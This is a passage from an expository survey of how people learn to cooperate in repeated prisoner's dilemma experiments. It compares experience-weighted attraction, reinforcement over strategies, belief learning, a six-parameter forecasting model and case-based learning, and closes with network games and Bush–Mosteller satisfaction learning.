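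Most pairs ended up cooperating. About a fifth did so from the start, while a small number, the slowest to settle, ended up defecting after more than 31,000 rounds. Ioannou and Romero explain that the expected blocks of these slow pairs had become so short that they were constantly changing strategy, much as if they were learning about single moves. The block formula gives a similar time. If a player's payoffs keep missing her expectations by a sixth of the payoff range, P takes about 30,000 rounds to fall from its starting value of 100 to 1.

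No laboratory session lasts that long. With a 99 percent continuation probability, a supergame averages 100 rounds, and a simulated player who starts at P = 100 would change strategy about once. The long-run frequencies are therefore weak evidence of how much people learn during an experiment, where the strategies they bring with them matter more.

### Learning from received payoffs alone

Hanaki and colleagues had earlier avoided the inference problem altogether by using reinforcement. If Ana learns only from the payoffs of strategies she has used, she doesn't need to know what the others would have earned. After each block, the new attraction of the strategy she used is

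0.9 × old attraction + 0.1 × average payoff in the block

and all other attractions stay the same. For the chosen strategy, this is what EWA does in the long run with φ = 0.9 and κ = 0. But at δ = 0, EWA would also cut every unchosen attraction by a tenth at each update. With 26 strategies to try, one that she left alone for 25 updates would lose 93 percent of its attraction without ever having failed.

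The model also accounts for what people have learned before they enter the laboratory. In a first phase, 1,000 simulated players start with no preference among the 26 strategies and learn for up to 500,000 rounds, occasionally changing partners. The attractions they end with become the starting attractions for a second phase, which copies a real experiment of 50 rounds with a fixed partner.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 9, 8, 2 and 1, only the four strategies in the first table had high probabilities after the first phase. Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common. Hanaki and colleagues point to its ability to exploit unconditional cooperators, since it goes on defecting as long as the partner keeps cooperating. Any two of these four strategies cooperate forever, so most simulated pairs cooperated in the second phase, as most of the human pairs had.

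That success is less impressive because, in the same game, reinforcement over single moves also produced cooperation once Hanaki and colleagues set λ to 4. Battle of the sexes is a better test. People often took turns getting their preferred outcome, and simulated players learned to do this when they could choose strategies that alternate. Neither fictitious play nor reinforcement over single moves reproduced this turn-taking.

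Hanaki and colleagues tried 324 combinations of parameters and chose the one with the best average performance across the four games. Three of the four chosen values lie at the edge of the range they tried. They compared the results with human play only broadly and left formal estimation to later work. The first phase also favours the model, because its players practise the same game that they will play in the laboratory.

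Ioannou and Romero object that reinforcement makes most sense when people don't know their foregone payoffs, and several experiments found that showing people those payoffs changes how they learn. The objection is weaker for strategies than for moves, because nobody can show Ana what another strategy would have earned her without knowing what Ben would have done in response.

### Strategies without a list

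With two-state automata, the modeler still has to choose the strategies in advance. In *A Model of Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Romero and Rosokha (2019) let simulated players search a continuous range of strategies. Each strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A grid with only ten values for each probability would contain 100,000 strategies.

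The players learn about regions of similar strategies. At first, one region contains every strategy. A player draws a strategy at random from a region, uses it for a supergame, and credits the payoff to the whole region. Once the values have settled, she splits the region in which they differ most from one side to the other. Regions therefore end up smaller where small changes in strategy matter more.

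Players with a high λ learned to cooperate, and those with a low λ learned to defect. The strategies that emerged were close to always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, even though no one had specified these in advance. All three are also prominent in experiments with people.

The learning is extremely slow, though. In an example with two free probabilities, payoffs of 50, 32, 25 and 12 and a continuation probability of 0.95, players first learned to defect, were still close to always defecting after 10,000 supergames, and cooperated only after about a million. It took this long because they had to discover grim trigger by chance while most partners were easy to exploit, even though grim trigger earns more than always defecting in that game once about 10 percent of partners use it. People who cooperate within their first few supergames must already have had the idea of such a strategy.

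### Games with a known last round

Learning about strategies can also explain why players in Bereby-Meyer and Roth's ten-round games ended one game by defecting and began the next by cooperating. If a player uses one strategy for the whole supergame, that strategy can include both moves, so the player hasn't changed strategy between games.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one. In Bereby-Meyer and Roth's data, they found that first-round cooperation rose from 61 percent in the first supergame to 93 percent in the last, while last-round cooperation fell from 22 to 7 percent.

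Their explanation is that people learn to use threshold strategies. A player using one cooperates until a planned round m, or until either player defects, and defects from then on. In games of eight or more rounds, fewer than half of the players behaved consistently with any threshold strategy in their first supergame. By their last supergame, more than three quarters did in all but one treatment. In early supergames, people defect, go back to cooperating and defect again, so learning to follow a threshold raises cooperation in the first rounds. But the best reply to a partner who will defect from round m is to defect from round m − 1, so cooperation slowly comes to end earlier in the game.

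In the new experiment, students played up to 30 supergames of four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. The table also shows how likely a partner must be to play grim trigger, rather than always defect, for a player to earn as much from grim trigger as from always defecting.

| Rounds | Temptation, exploited payoff | Grim-trigger partners needed | First-round cooperation, supergames 1–15 | Supergames 16–30 |
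|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87, 5 | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| 8 | 87, 5 | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| 4 | 63, 22 | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| 8 | 63, 22 | 19% | 80% | 88% |

The games in the two middle rows differ in length and payoffs but need the same share of grim-trigger partners, and their first-round cooperation rates did not differ significantly. So a longer game seems to encourage cooperation because players can gain more from cooperating, not because they find it harder to reason back from the last round.

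### A separate learning model for each person

Embrey and colleagues then fitted a learning model to each participant. Players choose among all the threshold strategies, tit-for-tat, and a suspicious version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. After each supergame, a player multiplies her old evidence by a constant factor φ and adds one unit for the strategy that best matches what her partner did. She then computes the expected payoff of each strategy and chooses by a logit rule. This is weighted fictitious play over strategies, which is EWA with δ = 1 and κ = 0. One additional parameter allows for mistakes in carrying out a strategy, and another lets those mistakes become rarer with practice. The average φ ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 across the four treatments.

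The model addresses the inference problem with a rule for ties. If several strategies match a partner's moves equally well, the threshold strategies share the credit and tit-for-tat gets none. For the four rounds in which Ana defected and Ben cooperated only once, Ioannou and Romero's count treats tit-for-tat and grim trigger alike, but under this rule Ana learns nothing in favour of tit-for-tat. Once everyone uses thresholds, the rule keeps cooperation from re-emerging through tit-for-tat, so it biases the model towards the unravelling it predicts.

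People may also favor strategies that punish. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* reports an experiment in which participants looked at histories of prisoner's-dilemma play and built strategies to fit them. When several strategies fitted equally well, participants tended to infer one that punishes.

The fitted model reproduced the rise of cooperation in early rounds and its fall in late ones, although nothing in it refers to particular rounds or supergames. Embrey and colleagues used it to simulate 1,000 supergames. With eight rounds and the milder payoffs, first-round cooperation declined slowly and stayed above 80 percent for a very long time. In the other three treatments, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. When the researchers gave the simulated players from the most cooperative treatment the harsher payoffs, cooperation collapsed in fewer than 50 supergames,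 so the payoffs mattered more than differences in how the two groups learned.

The forecast for the eight-round game with harsher payoffs deserves some caution. Among the real participants, first-round cooperation mostly stayed between 40 and 60 percent, with no clear trend over the supergames. The forecast also depends on mistakes becoming rare. If they persist, long-run cooperation is noticeably higher, though still below 30 percent. In addition, the model fits 15 parameters to at most 240 choices per person.

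### What people believe about their partners' strategies

The models of Ioannou and Romero and of Embrey and colleagues depend on players' beliefs, whereas reinforcement over strategies does not. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel later measured beliefs directly in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. They had participants forecast their partner's next move and used the forecasts to infer which strategies participants thought the partner might be using. Beliefs differed a good deal from person to person, but participants anticipated the right kinds of strategy for finite and indefinite games. The working-paper version also reports that most people's strategies made sense given their beliefs, and that people tended to underestimate how many others used less cooperative strategies, which helps explain why cooperation unravels so slowly.

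In *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gill and Rosokha (2024) asked participants directly which strategies they expected others to use. These beliefs strongly predicted cooperation and became more accurate with experience, and most people chose strategies that did well against the ones they expected. The results of both studies support models in which players think about the partner's strategy over models based on reinforcement alone, but they don't show that people form their beliefs by anything like Ioannou and Romero's count.

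### How much depends on the strategies allowed

Against a partner who always cooperates, a two-state automaton can cooperate forever, or defect from the second round on, but it can't cooperate for five rounds and then defect, because it can't count rounds. None of the 26 strategies can therefore produce the end-of-game defections that Embrey and colleagues found everywhere. Their own list, however, omits win-stay, lose-shift, the most common strategy in Hanaki and colleagues' simulations. Adding a third state would allow more forgiving strategies, such as one that defects only after two defections in a row, but there are 5,832 ways to specify a three-state automaton, against 64 for two states, even if many behave identically.

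The list also affects beliefs about the strategies on it. In the four-round example, Ana's belief in tit-for-tat was 36 percent with four candidates. With all 26, it is 10 percent after the same moves, because the count gives some weight to every strategy that explains even one recent round.

The choice of which strategies to list can decide whether cooperation survives. In the earlier example of ten rounds of mutual cooperation, suppose the temptation payoff were 6 instead of 5. With all 26 strategies on Ana's list, always defecting would be worth 3.1 per round, slightly more than the 3 she earned, so it would get full credit and she may well try it. If she left unconditional cooperation off the list, always defecting would be worth only 2.5 and get no credit. Embrey and colleagues left unconditional cooperation off for good reason, since even their most cooperative participant defected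 at least 34 times. Including a strategy that nobody uses can make simulated players overestimate how easily they can exploit their partners.

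## Predicting cooperation in 161 laboratory sessions

Models of learning among whole strategies depend heavily on which strategies the modeller lists. A model with only two strategies can predict average cooperation well. One strategy starts a supergame by cooperating and the other by defecting, and both then follow the same fixed responses. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used such a model to forecast cooperation in a laboratory session without using any of the participants' choices. As before, uncited calculations follow from the models' equations.

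### What happens after the first round

The data come from 17 papers and 28 treatments, with 2,612 participants and 232,298 choices. Everyone played indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas, met a randomly chosen partner in each supergame and saw the partner's moves without error. The median session had 21 supergames. Overall, people cooperated in 44 percent of rounds, and after the first round their choices depended strongly on what had just happened:

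| Previous round | Cooperated next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 97% |
| Player cooperated, partner defected | 31% |
| Player defected, partner cooperated | 33% |
| Both defected | 5% |

These responses were much the same in every treatment, but first-round cooperation varied widely. In an online appendix from 2022, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder report that the two players' first moves explain 58 percent of the variation in how much a person cooperates in the rest of the supergame. Adding the payoffs and the continuation probability q raises this to only 59 percent, and on their own they explain 19 percent. A model that predicts first moves correctly will therefore also predict most later moves correctly.

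### Measuring the risk of cooperating

Suppose Ana thinks Ben is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, and she chooses between the same two strategies. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and q = 0.75, a supergame lasts four rounds on average. Grim trigger earns her 12 if Ben plays it too and 3 if he always defects, an average of 7.5. Always defecting earns her 8 and 4 in the same two cases, an average of 6. Cooperation is then "risk dominant", meaning it is the better choice at even odds.

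The two averages are equal at q = 0.6. In general, write T for the temptation payoff, M for mutual cooperation, D for mutual defection and S for being exploited. Then

threshold = (T − M + D − S) / (T − S)

risk margin = q − threshold

The risk margin in this game is 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15. The economists Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo proposed the measure in 2011. It uses even odds only to define the threshold and doesn't assume that real players believe in them.

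For the same game, the condition for stable cooperation under EWA over single moves doesn't include q. If the modeller subtracts the lowest payoff before fitting, a lower payoff for being exploited, S, makes cooperation easier to sustain. Under the risk measure, a lower S makes cooperation harder to sustain. Reducing S from 0 to −5 raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers the margin to −0.05.

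The experiment in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) shows how much the margin matters once people have some experience. Its 266 students each played between 23 and 77 supergames. Defecting against a cooperator paid 50, mutual defection 25 and cooperating with a defector 12. The table gives the share of players who cooperated in the first round of a supergame.

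| q | Mutual cooperation pays | Risk margin | First supergame | All supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | −0.32 | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | −0.11 | 54% | 19% |
| 3/4 | 32 | −0.07 | 34% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.11 | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.14 | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.36 | 57% | 85% |

In the first supergame, cooperation is only weakly related to the margin. Over all supergames, the treatments rank in the same order by cooperation rate as by margin. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in every treatment except the first, so the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not predict well what people learn.

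The larger data set shows a similar pattern. First-round cooperation rose over a session when the margin was above 0.15, fell when it was negative, and stayed near 50 percent in between.

### A model with six parameters

In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model, three parameters determine how a player starts each supergame. With their average estimates, the rule is

log-odds of cooperating = −0.268 + 1.291 × risk margin + 0.182 × (C − D)

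Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of cooperating to the probability of defecting. C is the player's total earnings from earlier supergames that she started by cooperating, and D is her total from those she started by defecting. Payoffs are rescaled so that mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 1. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator then pays 2 and cooperating against a defector pays −0.5.

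The other three parameters are the probabilities of cooperating in later rounds. They are 99.5 percent after mutual cooperation, 1.2 percent after mutual defection, and 35.5 percent after only one player cooperated, regardless of which one.

In this game with q = 0.75, Ana has a 48 percent probability of cooperating in the first round of her first supergame. The next table shows how four possible supergames, each lasting four rounds, would change that probability.

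| First moves | Later rounds | Ana earns | Next chance of starting with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Both cooperate | 4 | 66% |
| Ana cooperates, Ben defects | Both defect | −0.5 | 46% |
| Ana defects, Ben cooperates | Both defect | 2 | 39% |
| Both defect | Both defect | 0 | 48% |

The risk margin has only a weak direct effect on cooperation. Raising it from 0 to 0.3 increases cooperation in the first supergame from 43 to 53 percent. Most of its influence comes through experience, because players who start by cooperating earn more when the margin is high. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder estimate that players' experience accounts for about 88 percent of the differences between treatments in predicted first-round cooperation by the end of a session.

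Experience also explains why cooperation is higher in sessions whose supergames happen to last longer. A cooperative start can lead to many rounds of mutual cooperation, while the gain from exploiting a partner comes at once. A version of the model that learned from the average payoff per round, which doesn't grow with the length of the supergame, fitted worse.

### The same model in EWA's terms

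The first-round rule is a special case of EWA, although Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder don't present it that way. The two options are the two ways to start a supergame, and each option's attraction is the sum of the payoffs that followed that start. This is cumulative reinforcement, with δ = 0, κ = 1, φ = 1 and a sensitivity λ of 0.182. The risk margin affects the rule through the starting attractions.

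The model therefore shares EWA's principle that received payoffs drive learning, but omits decay and foregone payoffs. Without decay, early payoffs can affect choices for a strangely long time. Suppose Ana starts ten supergames by cooperating and earns 4 in each. She will now start by cooperating 99.9 percent of the time. If every later partner defected against her from the start, this rate would take about 80 supergames to fall back to 50 percent, compared with about 17 if φ were 0.9.

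Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested a version with decay. It predicted slightly worse than the original, but the difference was well within the margin of error, so the data don't show that people never forget.

They did not test a version with foregone payoffs, where the difference could be large. If partners respond with the estimated probabilities in the same game with q = 0.75, Ana can expect to earn more by cooperating first, whatever her partner's first move, so her choice of a first move isn't a dilemma. Against a partner who starts by cooperating, she can expect to earn 3.9 in the supergame if she cooperates first and 3.0 if she defects first. Against a partner who starts by defecting, the figures are 0.5 and 0.1.

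A player with δ = 1 who knew these figures would learn to start by cooperating, whatever she had done before, whereas a player with δ = 0 who defected first and earned 3.0 would become more likely to defect again. In the actual sessions with margins between 0 and 0.15, first-round cooperation showed no clear trend, which fits a low δ better than a high one. But players may not know what they missed, because of the inference problem. The estimated responses are also averages over many people, and players who start by defecting may get different responses than those who start by cooperating.

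### How accurate the forecasts are

Each forecast comes from simulating a large population of players, all with the same six parameters, who play as many supergames as the real session had, each with its real length. The researchers chose the parameters that best reproduced cooperation over time in nine tenths of the sessions, then predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every session. The forecast for a session therefore uses the random lengths of its supergames but none of its players' choices.

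They compared the model with three machine-learning methods and with a regression on the risk margin alone. In one harder test, they predicted cooperation in sessions whose risk margins fell in a range excluded from the estimation. In another, they estimated the model on the first halves of some sessions and predicted the second halves of others. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in a session's cooperation rate, in percentage points.

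| Method | Familiar range of games | New range of games | Second halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Regression on the risk margin | 13.7 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12.0 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| Six-parameter model | 11.7 | 13.3 | 14.8 |

In the first column, the model's lead over machine learning is not statistically significant. Its lead is larger in the harder tests, where it significantly outperforms two of the three machine-learning methods and narrowly misses significance against the third. The comparison slightly favors machine learning, because the table shows whichever method did best in each test. However, 161 sessions is little data for training flexible algorithms.

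An error of 12 points is still substantial, but part of it may be unavoidable, because identical groups can reach different cooperation rates by chance. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated 10,000 supergames in each of Dal Bó and Fréchette's treatments, with 14 players per session. At a margin of −0.32, 90 percent of the simulated sessions ended with cooperation between 0 and 4 percent. At 0.36, the range was 54 to 100 percent. At 0.11, it was 0 to 79 percent, although all players had followed the same rule. With 1,000 players per session and every supergame at its expected length, the range at 0.11 narrowed to 44 to 49 percent.

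An experimenter who runs two or three sessions at such a margin could easily mistake luck for a treatment effect. The exact long-run figures are less reliable because slow forgetting would be hard to detect in a typical session. If a player keeps 99 percent of her experience after each supergame, the first supergame retains 82 percent of its influence after twenty more, but almost none after a thousand.

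### Do players learn about payoffs or about people?

The model has no beliefs, but Dal Bó and Fréchette had already described their own data with a belief-learning model. In that model, players choose between tit-for-tat and always defecting. A partner's first move reveals which strategy he is using, so players have no inference problem. They learn by weighted fictitious play, much as in Embrey and colleagues' model, and their random errors can shrink with experience.

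Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated the model separately for each person, leaving out the 20 percent who always made the same first move. When they simulated sessions with these estimates and put those players back in, cooperation was within about 5 percentage points of the real figures on average. The simulations used parameters fitted to the same people, so this isn't necessarily an improvement on the error of 12 points.

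Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder adapted the belief learning model and tested how well it predicted cooperation in new sessions. Its typical error was 13.8 points, significantly worse than their own model's 11.7. They did not fit EWA itself.

The two models differ in more than the learning rule, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement beats belief learning. The belief learners use fixed strategies, apart from occasional mistakes, while the reinforcement learners respond to a mismatch by cooperating about a third of the time. A third model, in which players use reinforcement learning to choose among always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, allows a closer comparison. Its error was 13.2 points, a little lower than that of belief learning, but it was slightly worse at predicting how cooperation changed over time. How players respond after the first round therefore seems to matter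 more for these forecasts than whether they learn from payoffs or from beliefs. A fairer test would combine belief learning with the six-parameter model's responses.

The two accounts disagree most about a player who defects first against a cooperator. In the six-parameter model, earning 2 points in that supergame lowers Ana's chance of starting with cooperation from 48 to 39 percent. A belief learner would instead conclude that cooperators are more common than she thought. If she began with even odds and uses fictitious play, tit-for-tat's expected lead over always defecting grows from 1.5 to 2.3 points per supergame, in the original payoffs.

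Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people were between 7 and 34 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their last partner had done so. Either belief learning or reinforcement could explain this, because the estimate combines players who had cooperated with players who had defected. Reinforcement also predicts a positive effect among those who had cooperated, since they earned more when their partner cooperated too. Looking only at players who had defected would separate the two explanations.

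Asking people what they believe gives more direct evidence. Gill and Rosokha had 394 students play 25 supergames with the payoffs from Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment and q = 0.75. In each supergame the students chose one of ten strategies, and in the first and last they also estimated how many others had chosen each one. Before anyone had played against another person, the average estimates matched the actual choices quite well, although they varied less with the payoff from mutual cooperation than behaviour did.

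Beliefs stated in the first supergame predicted cooperation throughout the experiment. People who scored high on a survey measure of trust responded more strongly to cooperative partners, while those who scored low responded more strongly to uncooperative ones. A model with a single learning rate for everyone can't capture this difference. Aoyagi and colleagues see lasting differences in beliefs as one reason groups in indefinitely repeated games struggle to settle on cooperation.

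These findings make it hard to accept that reinforcement fully explains people's behavior. It could still summarize their first moves, because both beliefs and payoffs improve when someone who starts by cooperating meets a cooperative partner.

### Self-tuning EWA predicts poorly

Nay and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Predicting Human Cooperation*, tested a version of EWA on new prisoner's dilemmas. They combined 168,386 decisions from eight earlier studies, covering 30 games. Some games had a fixed length and others a random one. In some, the payoffs were uncertain or the computer occasionally reversed a player's move.

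The researchers' own model consists of two logistic regressions, each of which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The first predicts a player's opening move from the features of the game. The second predicts later moves from the same features, both players' previous moves and the round number. They left out one game at a time, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the game left out. The table compares their model with self-tuning EWA and with a baseline that always forecasts the average cooperation rate.

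| | Two regressions | Self-tuning EWA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moves predicted correctly | 68% | 48% | 48% |
| Later moves predicted correctly | 86% | 62% | 62% |
| Typical error in a game's cooperation rate | 12.6 points | 19.4 points | 20.3 points |

Self-tuning EWA hardly improves on the baseline. One likely reason is that it pushes players towards defection after every outcome, at least when no payoffs are negative. As Nay and Vorobeychik point out, it also can't use any feature of a game besides its payoffs, such as the continuation probability. The result is strong evidence against self-tuning EWA over single moves, but little evidence about EWA with an estimated δ, or about EWA over whole strategies, which did much better in Ioannou and Romero's comparison.

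The regressions' 86 percent accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because predicting that people will repeat their last move is correct 85 percent of the time in Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's data. The two data sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but Nay and Vorobeychik also found that a player's own last move was the best predictor of the next one.

Their results also show that a model can predict averages with little information about learning. The first regression alone, which leaves out everything that happens during a game, had a typical error of 11.3 points, slightly but not significantly lower than the full model's.

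### Remembering similar situations

Case-based decision theory, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 1995, describes another way to learn from received payoffs. A player remembers past situations, what she did in them and what she earned. She values an action by adding up, over all the remembered occasions when she chose it,

similarity to the present situation × (payoff − aspiration)

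where the aspiration is the payoff she hopes for. A disappointing payoff counts against an action, and more so if the situation resembles the current one.

Guilfoos and Pape (2016), in *Predicting Human Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma Using Case-based Decision Theory*, applied that theory to an experiment by Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari. Groups of four played with payoffs of 30, 25, 10 and 5 and q = 0.95, and changed partners every round. In the first treatment, people knew nothing about their current partner. In the second, they saw their partner's past behaviour but not their identity, and in the third they saw both.

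When people know nothing about their partners, situations differ only in the round number, and similarity is multiplied by 0.37 with each round that passes. The model then resembles summed reinforcement learning with a φ of 0.37, except that payoffs are judged good or bad relative to the aspiration instead of zero, and players sometimes fail to store or recall a round. In the other two treatments, unlike in EWA, a player can draw mainly on her experience with partners whose records resemble her current partner's, so she can cooperate with one person and defect against the next.

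The estimated aspirations were between 10 and 15, above the payoff of 10 for mutual defection and well below the payoff for mutual cooperation. Two players who both defected would therefore be mildly dissatisfied and might try something else. In the treatment without information, however, the estimate was 10.45 with a standard error of 0.48, too close to 10 to show that mutual defection left players dissatisfied.

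Guilfoos and Pape's 15-parameter model had a typical error of 3 percentage points in average cooperation, compared with 4.7 for Camera and Casari's own 68-parameter regression. These errors aren't comparable with the 12-point error in the 161 sessions, because Guilfoos and Pape fitted their model to the same averages that it then reproduced, and took the first-round cooperation rate from the data. They also predict that cooperation should eventually rise again in longer games, most clearly where people see partners' records but not their identities. Nobody had used this pattern to fit the model.

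They did not compare the model with EWA on these data. *Estimating Case-Based Learning* (Guilfoos and Pape, 2020) found that case-based learning predicted better than reinforcement learning and self-tuning EWA, but in games with mixed equilibria. That is some reason to try adding similarity to EWA in social dilemmas, where a partner's record should matter even more.

### From averages to individuals

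Different populations can produce the same average cooperation rate. After a round in which one player cooperates and the other defects, about a third of people cooperate in the next. Everyone might cooperate a third of the time, or a third of people might always cooperate while the rest never do. A forecast of the session's cooperation rate may be equally accurate in both cases.

Conversely, identical players can appear to follow different strategies. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated Dal Bó and Fréchette's six treatments with players who all had the same six parameter values, then applied a standard method that sorts players into fixed strategies. In the most cooperative treatment, it classified 7 percent of the simulated players as constant defectors, 32 percent as tit-for-tat players and 30 percent as grim-trigger players. Among real people, the shares were 12, 33 and 36 percent.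 Chance had led the simulated defectors to defect early on, and the payoffs had reinforced their defection.

Someone who keeps defecting in an experiment may therefore have arrived inclined to defect or may have learned to defect during the experiment. Researchers have to follow individual choices to find out which. The simple model captures nearly everything predictable about session averages, but it misses more about individual choices. When Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predicted each person's next move from that person's actual history, the model gave the correct move a typical probability of 73 percent. Allowing three types of learner raised this to 75 percent, and a machine-learning method reached 80 percent. For session averages, adding a second type of learner reduced the typical error by only about 0.1 points.

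They also checked whether their procedure could recover the true model from simulated data. When all simulated players shared the same parameters, it significantly favoured the correct one of two reinforcement models in at least 98 percent of samples. When players following the six-parameter model differed from one another, that rate fell to 71 percent, though the procedure never significantly favoured the wrong model. The check did not include simulated belief learners, so it can't show whether the procedure would have misidentified a population of them as reinforcement learners.

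## Prisoner's dilemmas on networks: cooperation that depends on one's own last move

A player who must make the same move towards several partners can't punish one defector without also hurting the cooperators. In experiments with this rule, people responded to others' cooperation mainly when they had just cooperated themselves. Some modellers explain this by assuming that players learn from their own payoffs and have no wish to reciprocate, which would bring the behaviour close to EWA with a low δ.

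### One move for every neighbour

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) placed 169 students on a virtual 13-by-13 grid whose opposite edges were joined, so that everyone had eight neighbours. In each round, a student chose either to cooperate with all eight or to defect against all eight. From each neighbour, the student earned 7 cents if both cooperated, 10 cents for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing if the neighbour defected. The students then saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

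The same students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 in which the computer reshuffled everyone every round, then 58 more with fixed neighbours. Cooperation fell from above 50 percent to about 20 percent in the first part, stayed near 20 percent in the second, and fell from 32 percent to about 20 percent in the third.

Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues later ran a larger experiment in Zaragoza with the same payoffs and 52 rounds. They placed 625 people on a grid with four neighbours each and 604 on an irregular network where each had 2 to 16. Cooperation fell from about 60 percent to about 35 percent on both networks.

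The network made little difference, although in many simulations a grid protects cooperation by letting cooperators cluster. Those simulations often assume that players copy their most successful neighbour. In the fixed parts of Grujić and colleagues' experiment, more than 70 percent of moves fitted that rule, but about as many did when the researchers randomly shuffled the players' positions in the data, so chance could explain the match.

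Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the third part, their probability of cooperating again passed 50 percent once three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected rarely cooperated next, and did so slightly less often when more neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern "moody conditional cooperation", where "mood" refers to the player's own last move.

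### Seven ways to change a response

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, asked which updating rule could produce such players. Each of their 1,000 simulated players had three numbers: a fixed probability of cooperating after defecting, and a base and a slope for

probability of cooperating after cooperating = base + slope × share of neighbours who cooperated

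After every round, players changed these numbers by one of seven rules.

| Rule | How a player changes her numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | May copy a random neighbour who earned more | Depends on the network |
| Fermi rule | The same, but sometimes copies one who earned less | Depends on the network and the error rate |
| Death-birth rule | Copies a neighbour or keeps her own numbers, favouring high earners | Depends on the network |
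| Imitate the best | Copies the top earner nearby | Depends on the network |
| Voter model | Copies a random neighbour, whatever anyone earned | Cooperation stays near its starting level |
| Best response | Takes a small step towards what would have paid more | Everyone defects |
| Reinforcement | Strengthens responses that satisfied her | About 30% cooperate on every network |

On any network, a successful rule had to produce a realistic cooperation rate and settle on response numbers like those fitted to the experiments. Only reinforcement met these requirements. Imitation usually left only one set of response numbers in each run, and that set differed from run to run.

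The reinforcement rule compares a player's average payoff per neighbour with her aspiration, the payoff that would just satisfy her:

stimulus = (payoff − aspiration) / largest possible gap between a payoff and the aspiration

Suppose Ana defects and then cooperates. If the stimulus is positive, her probability of cooperating after a defection, z, becomes

z + g × stimulus × (1 − z)

where g is the learning rate. If the stimulus is negative, z replaces (1 − z). If she defects again instead, the signs reverse. The base and slope follow the same rule after she has cooperated. With payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, an aspiration of 0.5 and g = 0.1, full cooperation around her raises z from 0.40 to 0.43.

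The 30 percent cooperation rate is for an aspiration halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. An aspiration above the mutual-cooperation payoff gave a rate of about 50 percent, because players kept alternating between cooperation and defection. When aspirations adapted to the payoffs players received, cooperation settled around 20 percent.

However, the pattern the model should explain is partly built into its assumptions. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, point out that the base and the slope always change together and end up equal. Each update shrinks the gap between them, whether the player was satisfied or dissatisfied, and a stronger stimulus shrinks it more. Once they are equal, a player who has just cooperated is twice as likely to cooperate again when all her neighbours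 cooperated as when none did. Any outcome other than universal defection will therefore look like moody conditional cooperation.

### What the "EWA" runs tested

Cimini and Sánchez also report runs with EWA, but they simulated a mixture of two of their own rules, reinforcement and best response. Each update added γ times the reinforcement shift and 1 − γ times the best-response shift. They plotted results only for γ = 3/4, where cooperation lay between the levels each rule produced alone. They concluded that reinforcement must dominate for the results to resemble the experiments. The δ in their paper is the size of a best-response step, so they did not compare different weights on foregone payoffs in these runs.

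The mixture loosely resembles EWA, with γ = 3/4 playing a role similar to δ = 1/4. In each round, EWA credits every option with 1 − δ times what a reinforcement learner would credit and δ times what a belief learner would. But EWA's credits depend on the size of the payoffs, while a best-response step is the same size whether a player missed out on 1 cent or 100. Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), in *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, argue that EWA is a better model than such a mixture. The runs are therefore weak evidence about EWA.

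### Satisfaction in place of reciprocity

Ezaki and colleagues removed the built-in pattern. Each of their players has a single probability of cooperating, p, and doesn't see what the neighbours do. Their rule is a version of the Bush–Mosteller model, which Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in 1955. The stimulus is

s = tanh(c × (payoff − aspiration))

where c sets how strongly players react and the function tanh keeps s between −1 and 1. The probability p then changes as follows.

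| Last move | Satisfied (s above 0) | Dissatisfied (s below 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | p + s(1 − p) | p + sp |
| Defected | p − sp | p − s(1 − p) |

Suppose Ana has four neighbours, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, her aspiration is 0.5 and c = 0.4. The next table gives her new probability of cooperating.

| Ana's last move and old probability | No neighbour cooperated | Two did | All four did |
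|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, 50% | 40% | 69% | 88% |
| Defected, 50% | 40% | 12% | 3% |
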